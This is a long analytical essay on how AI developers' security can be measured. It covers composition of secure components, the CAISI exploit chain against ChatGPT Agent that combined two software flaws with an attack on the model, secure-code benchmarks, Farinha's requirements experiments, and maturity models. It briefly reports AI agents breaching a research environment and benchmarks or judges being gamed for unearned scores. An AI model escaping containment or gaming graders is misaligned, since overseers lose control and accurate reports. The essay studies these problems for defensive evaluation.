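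McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving* (1994) examined a wider family of confidentiality properties. These properties generally held when two systems ran side by side or when one passed its output to the next, but feedback again caused problems. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* shows that two systems can each meet the condition that several practical security tools enforce and still form an insecure system when they run together.

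An AI agent depends on feedback, because it reads the result of each command to choose the next one. The theorems mean that nobody can infer an agent's security from separate tests of the model, the browser and the login system, though they don't prove that any particular agent leaks.

A July 2025 test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, including websites where the user has logged in, is a practical example. Experts at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to the product, which helped them understand how its parts fitted together, and they later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), they found two new vulnerabilities. CAISI at first judged both unexploitable because protections elsewhere in the product seemed to block them.

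On further analysis, CAISI found that it could get past those protections by combining the two software flaws with an attack on the AI model. The full chain worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. (CyberScoop attributes the first, mistaken judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's own account attributes it to CAISI.)

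A grader who scored each vulnerability by whether an attacker could exploit it on its own would have given the product full marks on both. An attack that works half the time has about a 97% chance of working at least once in five independent tries. These details come from OpenAI, which had a reason to present the episode as a success, but NIST has confirmed that CAISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security problems in their systems.

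Writing items for combinations of components, instead of for single components, soon becomes impractical. A product with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The ChatGPT Agent chain involved at least three weaknesses of different kinds, so a team that specialised in only one kind might have missed it.

One of two good answers to this problem is to test the finished product from end to end, as the UK's AISI did with OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. It found configuration faults that let harmful material in or out of the product without triggering moderation. A test of the moderation filter alone could not have found these faults. OpenAI considered the end-to-end tests especially useful. But a tool or connection added later can still create a new chain.

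The other answer is to choose a security property that still holds when systems are combined. McLean identifies some, including separability, which roughly means that the secret and public sides of a system behave independently of each other. If two systems both have it, so does their combination, even with feedback. But requiring separability makes a system less useful. An assistant that reads confidential files to draft emails about them can't keep the two sides independent. Where to accept that limitation is a design decision, so the person checking it has to look at the design.

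### Features that nobody built

Dijkstra concluded from the multiplier that, since nobody can test every case, programmers should write programs simple enough to understand and remove "bug-generators" instead of building better tools for finding bugs. His main example was the "goto" statement, which lets a program jump between any two points and makes its behaviour hard to follow. A team that bans it prevents many errors but can't identify or count them.

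Giving researchers an interface with no function for reading out weights is the same kind of choice. Any benchmark items on how well such a function resists misuse would have nothing to test.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 items, ten concern weight export. Two teams each pass 80 of the other 90. One team built an export function, protected it well, and passes all ten export items, while the other decided not to build one.

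| How the benchmark treats missing features | Team with an export function | Team without one |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the ten items out of the total | 90% | 89% |
| Counts them as failures | 90% | 80% |
| Counts them as passes | 90% | 90% |

None of these rules ranks the second team higher, even though it has removed a route to the weights that the first team must keep defending. The export function may still have flaws after passing ten tests, and a future update could introduce new ones.

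Some good safeguards also don't show up in a company's results. Herley gives the example of lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers' experience unless the ship sinks. Someone who compared ships with and without lifeboats after a hundred safe crossings would find no benefit. Similarly, a control that stops someone with a stolen password from reaching the weights shows no benefit until somebody steals a password.

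A fixed benchmark for all developers can't list every dangerous feature that each of them might have decided against. Testers can check that a particular feature is absent. For example, they can ask the service for the weights in every way they can think of, or search its code for anything that reads them. They can also directly test a written requirement, such as one that no single employee can move the weights off the server. An experimenter can give a model such requirements in advance and count how many its code meets. But somebody first has to write the requirements for that particular system.

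A test also can't show whether a function was left out on purpose. The export function may be missing because the team saw the danger, or because nobody has asked for it yet. In the second case, an engineer may add it next month to save a colleague some time. Even when a team leaves something out deliberately, it has to make sure it stays out, as OpenAI's network misconfiguration of September 2026 showed.

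### Practices that exist only over time

A single inspection can't show whether a company patches its software regularly. Scans of two companies on the same day could find no unpatched flaws at either, even though one installs every fix within three days, all year round, and the other ignored its updates for ten months and caught up the week before.

Clarkson and Schneider use a similar example of a policy that can't be checked from a single run. A provider might promise that its service's mean response time over all runs is under one second. Whether one slow response is acceptable depends on how fast the others were. If the promise has no end date, no finite record can disprove it, because enough fast responses later would bring the average down. The same is true when a company promises to patch quickly "on average". To make the promise testable, the company has to name a period, such as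 the calendar year 2026.

Even then, average patch time may be the wrong measure, because an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, as in the LastPass breach. Suppose a company has 20 serious flaws in a year, patches 19 in two days and leaves one open for 300 days. Its mean patch time is about 17 days, its median is two days, and it patched 95% of the flaws within a week.

Improvement can also be seen only over a longer period of observation. AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025, with meetings about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports and responded by changing the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its filters. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding an attack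 that worked generally took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

A benchmark run in August could have measured the final strength of those safeguards, but not the months OpenAI spent repairing them, which are better evidence of how it might handle the next weakness. That evidence is still limited, because a company may respond faster to a government institute it meets every week than to an unknown researcher or a warning from its own staff. OpenAI fixed CAISI's findings within one business day in 2025, but in 2026 it let the ExploitGym run continue for a week after an alert.

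Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* lists practices that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was continuing to invest in, including network isolation, monitoring, patching and access controls. All of these can weaken without anyone intending it, for instance when staff who see many false alarms start to dismiss real ones.

A developer could measure some of this with drills. It might plant a harmless flaw in one of its systems, or send a false alert at three in the morning, and time the response. Such drills would be good evidence if they were repeated without warning, but they would require access to the company's systems and many months of observation. They would be more like an audit than a benchmark that anyone can run on a released model.

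### Checklists for a discipline

One could still argue that any discipline consists of steps, which an evaluator can score. Threat modelling, for example, might become five items: whether a threat model exists, whether it names the likely attackers, whether it covers suppliers, whether a second person reviewed it, and whether the team updated it in the past year. Savola's *Identification of Basic Measurable Security Components in Software Intensive Systems* develops this idea into a method that breaks down high-level security requirements until each component is measurable.

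At a 2006 workshop on security metrics, Andrew Jaquith made a practical argument for starting with whatever is measurable, in a debate with Bellovin on whether metrics were too hard. According to USENIX's summary, Jaquith wanted measures that were consistent, cheap to gather, numerical and specific to their context. He admitted that measurement without an underlying model would not be enough in the end, but urged his colleagues to start measuring something.

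Checklists are poor at scoring activities that people can do well or badly. They work for some controls, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login for every account, where a yes is most of what an evaluator wants to know. A no is informative for almost any item, since an activity that wasn't done can't have been done well. But two teams can both have a threat model that a colleague reviewed last month, even if one spent three weeks on it and the other copied a template in an afternoon.

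OpenAI's response to the alert of 27 June 2026 would have done well on a checklist. An evaluator could have ticked off a monitoring tool, an alert, a trace to its source and a review by on-call staff. But the staff made the mistake that mattered when they advised letting the run continue.

The evaluator could add a fifth item, asking whether the staff made the right decision. To mark it, an expert would have to judge what the staff could see in that particular case, how serious the alert should have looked and what the company would have lost by stopping the run. Recording that judgement as a 1 or a 0 makes it easier to add up, but leaves out the expert's reasons, which the company would need to do better next time.

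Adding up the items is also hard because someone has to decide how much each one counts. Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans observe in *Measuring Security* that every security metric depends on assumptions and abstractions. Evidence for choosing the weights is scarce. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed greatly on the importance of common advice for users. An older NIST report found that relatively little had been published about security metrics that had proved useful in practice. The same doubt applies to maturity scores, which rate a company by the security activities it carries out.

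Checklists also tend to grow. New attacks justify new items, but Herley argues that no observation can prove an item unnecessary, because the attack it guards against might still come. Even if each item is sensible, following all of them can become impossible. Using a different password for every account protects the others when one leaks, but Herley cites a calculation that remembering reasonably strong passwords for 100 accounts would be like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

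## What changes when the model is given the security requirements?

Many benchmarks for secure code ask a model for a working program without listing the security requirements, then attack the result. A model can lose marks because it can't write a safeguard, which Pedro Farinha calls a capability failure in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*. It can also lose them because it didn't know the task required a safeguard it could have written, which he calls a specification failure. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, although a capability failure needs a better model and a specification failure may need only better instructions.

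Some evidence of specification failures predates Farinha's work. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) found that for some applications, such as a message board, models that mostly wrote insecure code almost always wrote secure code when given a security reminder. *Poster* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026), however, criticizes existing benchmarks for often stating the security requirements explicitly, when real requests are often vague or incomplete.

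Insecure code is still a failure when the prompt left out the security requirements. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DualGauge* that each of the benchmark's security tests specifies an attack that must not succeed, such as reading a file outside the permitted folder, and accepts any defence that stops it. They argue that such an attack would be unacceptable wherever the program was used. Most people who hire a programmer would expect this protection without having to ask for it. For someone who types a plain request, a low score is therefore a fair warning of insecure code, whatever the cause.

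### Farinha's experiment

In October 2026 Farinha, who works for the software security company Shiftleft, reported the effect of giving a model the security requirements just before it writes the code. The requirements came from his own security-by-design manual, which he had turned into a database where each requirement has a permanent identifier and a source. A server matches terms in the task description to groups of requirements and returns the ones it selects, without code examples or solutions.

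The manual requires more of riskier applications. An organisation that follows it assigns each application to one of three levels based on exposure, sensitivity of data and possible impact, and a security engineer has to approve the classification for the upper two. The benchmarks don't classify their tasks, so Farinha used the middle level for all of them.

For the DualGauge test, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, wrote short programs for 59 of the Python tasks, a random third. It wrote each program once from the task alone and once after consulting the server. A language model then judged most of the test results.

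BaxBench supplied 28 web applications to build. In the main run, a separate agent chose requirements from the server's answer and added them to the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote the application in a single call. In two more runs, Claude Code both consulted the server and wrote the applications, using the web frameworks FastAPI and Flask.

Farinha also ran BaxBench's "oracle" prompt, which names the weaknesses the tests check for. Vero and colleagues call this prompt unrealistic because a developer can rarely know those weaknesses in advance, and use it to estimate the best result prompting could achieve. Each condition had only one solution per task.

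### Results on the two benchmarks

On DualGauge, security improved substantially.

| DualGauge measure | Task alone | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passing all security tests | 26 of 59 (44.1%) | 46 of 59 (78.0%) |
| Individual security tests passed | 287 of 371 (77.4%) | 345 of 371 (93.0%) |
| Tasks passing all functional tests | 25 of 59 (42.4%) | 20 of 59 (33.9%) |
| Tasks passing all tests of both kinds | 12 of 59 (20.3%) | 18 of 59 (30.5%) |

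With the security requirements, the model's code went from failing to passing the full set of security tests on 23 tasks and from passing to failing on three, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). Some of the largest gains were against attacks that reach files outside the permitted folder, where the code passed 30 of 34 tests instead of 16, and against forged log entries, where it passed all nine instead of none.

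The joint result, for programs that are both secure and correct, is less certain. Eight tasks improved and two got worse. If the requirements made no difference, each of these ten tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would be:

2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 2^10 = 112 / 1,024 ≈ 11%

That is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Farinha chose the joint measure as the main one before the run and added the significance test for fully secure tasks afterwards.

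The BaxBench results show why the joint measure matters.

| BaxBench run and prompt | Working applications, of 28 | Working and secure | Secure share of working applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, task alone | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Single call, with requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Single call, tested weaknesses named | 27 | 23 | 85% |
| Agent with FastAPI, task alone | 23 | 16 | 70% |
| Agent with FastAPI, with requirements | 18 | 15 | 83% |
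| Agent with Flask, task alone | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| Agent with Flask, with requirements | 19 | 16 | 84% |

In the single-call run, the share of working applications that were secure rose from 65% (17 of 26) to 86% (18 of 21). Most of the increase came from the drop in working applications. If 26 had still worked, 18 secure ones would have made 69%. The two percentages also describe different sets of applications, so they don't measure the effect of the requirements on the same programs.

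A fairer comparison uses the 17 applications whose security tests finished both with and without the requirements. Four were insecure only when the model was not given the requirements, and none were insecure only when it was. This is encouraging, but if the requirements made no difference, all four would still go the same way by chance one time in eight. The security tests failed to finish for ten applications with the requirements and five without, because the applications written with the requirements were stricter and more of them refused the inputs that the exploits need.

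The joint measure didn't improve significantly on either benchmark. The BaxBench result is weak evidence that the requirements don't help, since by Farinha's calculation the experiment had only about a 14% chance of detecting a 12.5-percentage-point improvement.

### Code that is too strict for the test

Six applications in the single-call run worked until the security requirements were added to the model's prompt. Two then failed because of ordinary programming errors. The other four were stricter than the tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used "pass1", and another would not start with the 11-character secret that BaxBench supplied.

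This can also make an application lose its security result, as one login service shows. Its specification declares two fields for a login request, email and password. The requirements added to the prompt included rejecting unknown fields, and the service did so. BaxBench's functional test registers two users and then logs in by sending the same data again, including each user's name. The service rejected the undeclared name field, so the test recorded that a valid login had failed.

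One of the three security tests logged in the same way and ended without a result, so the application had no security verdict either. The version without the requirements accepted the extra field, passed the functional tests and withstood every exploit. It isn't obvious that the stricter service was right to reject the field. Rejecting unknown fields can stop an attacker from adding a value such as "role: administrator", but many web services ignore extra fields so that older client programs keep working.

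Farinha reran the tests on the agents' applications using passwords of at least eight characters, longer secrets and card numbers with valid check digits, all based on published standards. With FastAPI, 20 applications built with the security requirements both worked and were secure, compared with 17 built without them. With Flask, there were 19 either way. He chose these changes after seeing the original results, so the rerun suggests, but doesn't confirm, why the requirements hadn't increased the number of applications that were both working and secure.

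Strictness explains only part of the loss on DualGauge. Of the 23 tasks that became fully secure, 17 failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributes seven of these failures to a security requirement that the test didn't expect, four to details the task never stated, four to problems running the code, and two to the model's own errors.

### Safeguards that earn no marks

One DualGauge task asks for a function that calculates the nth Fibonacci number with a loop and returns an error for negative numbers, non-integers and conditions that would cause an infinite loop. The model limited n to 100,000 when it was given the security requirements, but without them it checked only the type and sign of n.

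A security test then requested Fibonacci number 10^15 from both versions. The version with the limit returned an error within 190 milliseconds. The other kept calculating until the test software stopped it after 60 seconds. Even at ten million steps a second, the calculation would have taken more than three years. An attacker could use such a request to tie up a server, but the judge passed both versions.

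The judge made the mistake; the item was sound, because its stated expectation was a proper check on input size. The model also deserves some of the credit for the limit, since the requirement it cited was about failing in a controlled way and didn't mention a maximum in its name.

BaxBench doesn't score other safeguards because no item covers them. Farinha searched the 84 application files from the single-call run for those safeguards.

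| Control | Task alone (28 files) | Tested weaknesses named (28 files) | With requirements (28 files) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on requests or resources | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| General handler for unexpected errors | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Public API documentation switched off | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Limits on field length | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| Keeping sensitive or unsafe text out of logs | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Lockout after failed logins | 0 | 0 | 5 |

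The prompt that named the tested weaknesses produced few of these controls, though it did best on the joint measure in the single-call run. A developer who wanted only a high BaxBench score would have little reason to add them. However, the search checked only whether the controls were present, not whether they worked. A login lockout can even let an attacker shut out legitimate users.

The longer list also omitted a weakness that the tests caught. In one scenario, the server returned 41 requirements, but none covered search patterns designed to take an extremely long time to process. The application failed the test for this weakness with or without the requirements, but passed when the prompt named it.

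### Measuring conformance

Farinha proposes that benchmarks report conformance alongside the weaknesses they find:

conformance = applicable requirements that the code satisfies / all applicable requirements

Each requirement would have a trace, a link to the code that implements it. In the login service, a comment beside the line that rejects unknown fields gives the requirement's identifier, VAL-002, so a reviewer can find the code for that requirement and check it.

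The single-call run suggests that models can produce such traces. When given the requirements, the model cited identifiers in 27 of the 28 files, 468 times in total, and only four citations named a requirement it hadn't received. Farinha checked 202 citations of requirements that correspond to a single control and found the control somewhere in the same file for 192 of them (95%).

However, a comment doesn't prove that the code is secure. In two of the 371 security verdicts on the DualGauge code written with the requirements, the judge cited an identifier in a comment as a reason to pass the code. An evaluator who trusted such comments would reward a model for writing them.

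Farinha didn't calculate conformance in this experiment. He plans to do so in a separate study, which requires three things:

- a fixed list of applicable requirements for each task, which the researchers take from existing standards instead of writing it themselves
- a record of which requirements the model received, which its code cites and which the code satisfies
- automated tools for requirements that a program can check, and experts for the rest, who must not know which condition produced the code.

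Suppose 20 requirements apply to a program. The server delivers 15 of them to the model, and the code satisfies 12 of those and none of the other five. Delivery is 75% complete, and the code conforms to 60% of the 20 requirements. Five failures come from the server and three from the model. This breakdown, which an ordinary benchmark score would not give, shows the developer where to make repairs.

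A conformance score depends on which requirements are on the list. If the list omits slow search patterns, as Farinha's server did, an application could score 100% and still be easy to disable. As with any checklist, the percentage can also give a minor requirement as much weight as a serious one.

### General and specific requirements

*Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether security requirements written for a particular application work better than a general standard. An agent running GPT-5.3-Codex built a tennis court booking service. In one condition, the agent received only the functional specification. In another, it also received the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a widely used public list of security requirements. In the last, it received a security model of the booking service.

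The researchers generated the service three times in each condition and ran 221 tests that the agent hadn't seen. The table gives the most common number of failures overall and in some of the 15 test categories.

| Tests | Specification only | With ASVS | With the specific security model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business logic (43) | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Administrator safety (4) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Input validation (38) | 9 | 7 | 7 |
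| Authorisation (30) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement with the interface specification (34) | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| All tests (221) | 50 | 42 | 36 |

Eight of the 14 failures that the specific model removed were in business logic. A general standard can require an agent to check permissions, but it can't specify that a manager may change bookings only at their own courts, or that nobody may demote the last administrator. The specific model did no better than ASVS on input validation, where the rules are much the same for every web service.

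Runs of the same condition differed by at most two failures, so random variation probably doesn't explain the differences between conditions. But all nine runs built the same service with the same model, and the researchers were testing their own method. Some of the 221 tests also check ordinary function, and even the best condition failed 36 of the 221.

The security model links each part of the system to a threat, a requirement, a rule for the code, a test and the resulting evidence. Grynets and colleagues define a measure, much like Farinha's conformance, of the share of specified requirements that the code implements. They didn't calculate it either, because they hadn't mapped the requirements to the code.

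Someone still has to write the specific requirements. In a separate test, the researchers asked a language model to identify the threats to a system that isolates web browsers. It fully identified five of the 11 threats on an existing list and partly identified the other six. They conclude that a list of threats drafted this way still needs expert review.

### How far the finding extends

Other researchers have also found that naming the relevant risks makes code safer. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had one model predict the likely weaknesses in a task, without seeing the tests, and pass them to the model that wrote the code. The content of the advice mattered. On one benchmark, 91.2% of programs were safe when the prompt named relevant weaknesses, compared with 44.2% when it named random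 ones.

For strong models, however, simply asking for secure code may achieve most of the gain. The six commercial models that Xu and colleagues tested wrote safe code 21.8% of the time when given only the task, 84.3% when the prompt also asked for secure code, and 95.4% when it named the relevant risks. The 21.8% figure is especially low partly because some tasks explicitly ask for unsafe functions.

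Farinha's experiment did not test a simple security reminder, which is a serious gap. In BaxBench's published results, 66.1% of Claude Opus 4.5's applications were working and secure when it was given a general instruction to follow security best practices. That instruction produced about four-fifths of the gain that came from naming the tested weaknesses. Any mention of security might therefore have produced some of the improvement that Farinha measured, even without his manual.

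Security instructions harm functional correctness more in some studies than in others. On 119 tasks, Xu and colleagues raised the share solved with correct and secure code from 49.7% to 69.6%, though only one of ten attempts at a task had to be both. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents the harder task of adding features to real projects that averaged 236,000 lines of code. Security hints, including the exact type of weakness to avoid, made the code more secure but reduced functional correctness by about seven percentage points. *RealSec-bench* (2026) also reports that security prompts helped some models but made other models' code less functional. The models it tested solved none of the cryptography tasks, which suggests that some failures come from a lack of capability.

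Many failures don't fit neatly into either of Farinha's categories. Patir and colleagues examined a sample of failed programs and found that nine of ten failures to control input involved an incomplete safeguard. Since the model had already included some protection, simply telling it that protection was required might not have helped, though a more detailed requirement might have.

Farinha's samples are small, and each experiment used one model. He also spent a day revising the instructions for the DualGauge run, using trial runs that included 33 of the 59 tasks in the final test. The manual and the server were already final, but the instructions may have suited those 33 tasks unusually well. At first, 11 programs written with the requirements were both secure and correct, slightly fewer than the 12 written from the task alone. A later repair to the test software raised the 11 to 18 but barely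 changed the security result.

Farinha designed the manual, the database and the server that he tested. He discloses this and has published the generated code and his records, so others can check his work. But experts haven't reviewed the requirements, nobody checked whether the server selected the right ones, and he alone decided why each program failed. In most of the DualGauge sessions, the server's answer was so long that the agent read only part of it.

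Farinha's comparison of results with and without the security requirements is more reliable than the scores themselves. Patir and colleagues tested the same agent and model on a later version of DualGauge, with a different judge and more tasks, and 19.4% of the Python programs passed all the security tests, compared with Farinha's 44.1% without the requirements.

The DualGauge result is good evidence that one agent wrote more secure short programs when it received a list of requirements, and the BaxBench result is consistent with this. Neither experiment involved an organisation. Farinha set the risk level himself, and no team had to work out the threats to a real product, approve an exception or keep the requirements up to date for years. An AI developer could connect a server like his to its coding agents in an afternoon and still have nobody responsible for checking whether the code meets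 the requirements.

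## Can a security programme be measured directly?

Companies developed several ways to judge a software supplier's whole security programme long before they began buying AI models. Some methods count the security activities a supplier carries out or grade how thoroughly it does them, and others lead to a certificate or an accountant's report. All of them cover people and routines that a test of a model can't assess. But a company can follow many good security practices and still suffer a breach, and there is little evidence on how much a high score lowers the odds of one.

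### Counting activities

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is essentially a count of companies' software security activities. Gary McGraw, who later co-founded the Berryville Institute, published the first edition in 2009 with Sammy Migues and Brian Chess. In *BSIMM*, McGraw describes it as a study of existing software security programmes, not a how-to guide. The three drew up a framework of topics, interviewed people who worked in secure software development, and listed the activities they found. *The current state of security* (2024) reports that the 2022 edition, BSIMM13, has 125 activities from interviews with 130 companies. Some concern governance, such as how a company organises and measures its programme. Others concern shared knowledge (including organisation-wide threat models), development work, and the configuration and maintenance of software in use.

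BSIMM assessors score a company by interviewing its staff, gathering evidence and giving credit for each activity they observe. A company with 50 of the 125 activities can then see whether similar companies have 30 or 70, and which common activities it lacks. Black Duck, which now runs BSIMM, says the 16th edition covers more than 100 organisations and that every activity is in the model because several of them perform it.

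BSIMM is therefore a good guide to which practices are common, but not to which ones work. It sorts activities into three levels by how often assessors find them, so level 3 activities are rarer but not proven to be more effective. Likewise, the 43% increase in automated, event-driven security testing that Black Duck reports in BSIMM15 shows that the practice is spreading, but not that it prevents breaches. Companies also adopt some practices because they are required to. Black Duck links the growing use of software bills of materials (lists of a program's components) to US government rules.

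### Grading maturity

OWASP, a community of software security specialists, publishes the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), which grades a company from 0 to 3 on each of 15 security practices. Each practice has two strands and three maturity levels, with one question for each strand at each level. The score for each answer depends on how much of the company's software the practice covers: 0 for none, 0.25 for some applications, 0.5 for at least half and 1 for most or all. An answer can score above 0 only if the company meets the quality criteria listed with the question. The grade for the practice is the sum of the three levels' average scores.

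Suppose a developer does basic threat assessment for most of its applications in both strands (1 and 1). It meets the second level for half of them in one strand and for some in the other (0.5 and 0.25), and does nothing at the third level. Then:

grade = (1 + 1)/2 + (0.5 + 0.25)/2 + 0 = 1.375 out of 3

SAMM's quality criteria make it more demanding than a list of activities, but it counts applications without regard to what they protect. A developer that has assessed 95 of its 100 applications gets the full mark for coverage, even if one of the other five is the service that stores the model weights.

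Averages across practices are even harder to interpret because maturity levels are ranks, and the step from level 1 to level 2 may reduce risk much more than the step from level 2 to level 3. *Bad security metrics* (Flater, 2018) uses measurement theory to identify metrics with intrinsic weaknesses before companies spend much on them. Flater notes that people in the field generally accept that few security metrics predict as well as their uses require.

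### What certificates attest

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires a company to assess its risks, choose controls to deal with them, check the results and correct what fails. An outside body audits the company and issues a certificate that lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. The certificate attests that the company has a working system for managing security, but not that it chose the strongest controls, because the standard, like NIST's framework, lets each company choose controls based on its own risk assessment.

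SOC 2 is a report by an independent accountant on the controls around a service. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six or twelve months. The Type 2 report lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions, so a customer learns far more from reading it than from seeing only "SOC 2 compliant" on a website.

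A company decides what its ISO certificate and SOC 2 report cover. An AI developer could hold a certificate and a clean report for its customer service while neither covered its research environment, the part that failed at OpenAI in 2026. A bank can easily guard against this by reading the scope statement and asking where the developer keeps its model weights.

### Scores for AI security

Several organisations have adapted these methods to AI. *MLSMM* (2023) proposes a maturity model for machine learning that groups security practices by stage of model development and describes three levels for each practice. The paper presents this as an initial, untested idea. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) has twelve categories and five levels. It is for companies defending AI they already use, so the bank could apply it more easily to itself than to its supplier.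 UVCyber, which sells assessments, interviews a company's leaders about 64 activities and rates each as unobserved, emerging or established. A pilot project therefore gets a lower rating than a control the company applies repeatedly.

These assessments need the company's cooperation, but outsiders can still score what a developer publishes. After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve developers published frontier safety frameworks, policies that describe how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It also published its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations and suggested improvements, so that a developer or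 a critic can dispute each one.

Suppose that 2 of the 100 points in such a score depend on whether the developer commits to pausing a test after a serious alert. A framework that sets a deadline and names the person responsible might earn both points, one that promises to "respond promptly" might earn half a point, and one that doesn't mention the subject would earn none. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a serious alert would earn the same high mark whether or not the staff on duty obeyed it.

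Ratings of this kind measure commitments, which have some value because legislators already use the frameworks as a reference and outsiders can check a precise promise. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), an earlier proposal, also aims to create competition between developers. It grades frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to help the graders. But a developer can improve its grade in an afternoon by rewriting the document, without doing the months of work that better security takes.

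### The argument from software security

McGraw's Berryville Institute of Machine Learning thinks AI security should follow the path software security took. According to the institute's summary of *No Security Meter for AI*, AI security in 2026 resembles software security in 1998. The software security industry then concentrated on penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, and on buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. Most security specialists who work on AI now talk about red teaming and prompt injection, which the institute considers their equivalents.

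Over the following decades, software specialists moved from attacking finished programs to examining their source code, and then to looking for risks in their architecture. Eventually they began to measure the process that produced the software. The institute's main example of this is BSIMM. The institute says a similar move will "probably" work for AI, and recommends that companies adopt good assurance processes in the meantime. It argues against relying on benchmarks instead, citing work at UC Berkeley that found eight prominent tests of AI agents could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing a single task.

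McGraw told Goldman that nobody had to panic "when software swamped the world", and recalled when banks realised they had become software companies. The comparison is convincing for much of what an AI developer has to protect. Passwords, suppliers, servers and source code need the same care at OpenAI as at a bank, as the Mixpanel breach showed.

BSIMM observes what many companies do, but only about a dozen companies develop the most advanced AI models. If all of them contain their agents badly, a survey will record bad containment as normal practice. This is a real possibility, since at least two leading developers had serious containment failures in 2026. The software industry's history also doesn't show that measuring process made software safer, only that the industry came to measure it. McGraw co-wrote BSIMM and so has a reason to think well of it, though he stopped working directly on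 it after the ninth edition.

### Presence, quality and effect

A process score could be useful even without proof that it reduces breaches, but readers have to know what it measures. An organisation can adopt a practice without doing it well, and even a practice done well may not make much difference.

| Practice | Presence | Quality | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | A second person approves each change | Reviewers catch flaws planted as a test | Fewer flaws in released software |
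| Access control | A rule limits who may read the weights | Staff lose access on the day they change jobs | Fewer thefts through old accounts |
| Incident response | Somebody is on call at all hours | That person stops a dangerous job in time | Less damage from each intrusion |

BSIMM mainly measures whether security practices are present. SAMM and UVCyber's ratings also try to measure the quality of those practices. To learn what effects the practices have, researchers have to compare scores with what later happened, and few have done so. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a review of research on building security into rapid software development, found very few empirically validated security metrics.

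### Practices and flaws in software packages

Open-source software is a good place to look for effects, because both the practices and many of the flaws are public. The Open Source Security Foundation's Scorecard automatically inspects projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It has 18 checks, each worth up to ten points, and takes a weighted average:

total = (weight 1 × mark 1 + weight 2 × mark 2 + …) / (weight 1 + weight 2 + …)

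The weights run from 2.5 for a minor check, such as whether the project has a licence, to 10 for a critical one. Scorecard mostly measures whether something is present. Its security policy check, for example, looks for a file called SECURITY.md, which doesn't show whether anyone follows the policy.

Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, compared these scores with the reported vulnerabilities of 2,422 packages (reusable pieces of JavaScript or Python code). Each extra point was associated with about half a vulnerability more, although they had expected packages with higher scores to have fewer. The total score explained only 4% of the variation in vulnerability counts between packages, and models that used the individual practices explained at most 12%.

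These findings do not show that good practices cause flaws. The packages averaged 72 million downloads, and popular software may attract both careful maintainers and more people looking for flaws. The sample also left out every package without a reported vulnerability, including any that good practices had kept free of flaws. The scores reflected a single point in time, while the vulnerability counts covered each package's whole history, so a project that tightened its practices after a bad year would have had both a high score and many flaws.

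Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, corrected several of these problems. They studied 146,951 JavaScript packages, including ones without known flaws, and counted only vulnerabilities that were open at the time of the study. They included vulnerabilities in other software that the packages depended on, and allowed for differences in age, size, popularity, developer activity and number of dependencies. This time, packages with higher scores had fewer open vulnerabilities. They also matched packages that scored above the median with similar ones below it, and estimated that a high score meant 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities. The mean number per package was 16.4 and the median was one.

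The regression leaves the size of the effect unclear. Its coefficient was −1.4, which Zahan and Williams read as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point. But they also say their models use a logarithmic link. In such a model, −1.4 would mean about 75% fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point, because e^−1.4 is about 0.25.

The comparison is also partly circular, because the total includes a check for open vulnerabilities. Ten checks gave a result for nearly every package, and the vulnerability check makes up 13% of their combined weight (7.5 of 57.5) under the 2022 paper's weights. A project that fixed ten known vulnerabilities would therefore gain about 1.3 points without changing any other practice, which is a large gain when about 90% of the packages scored 3.6 or less.

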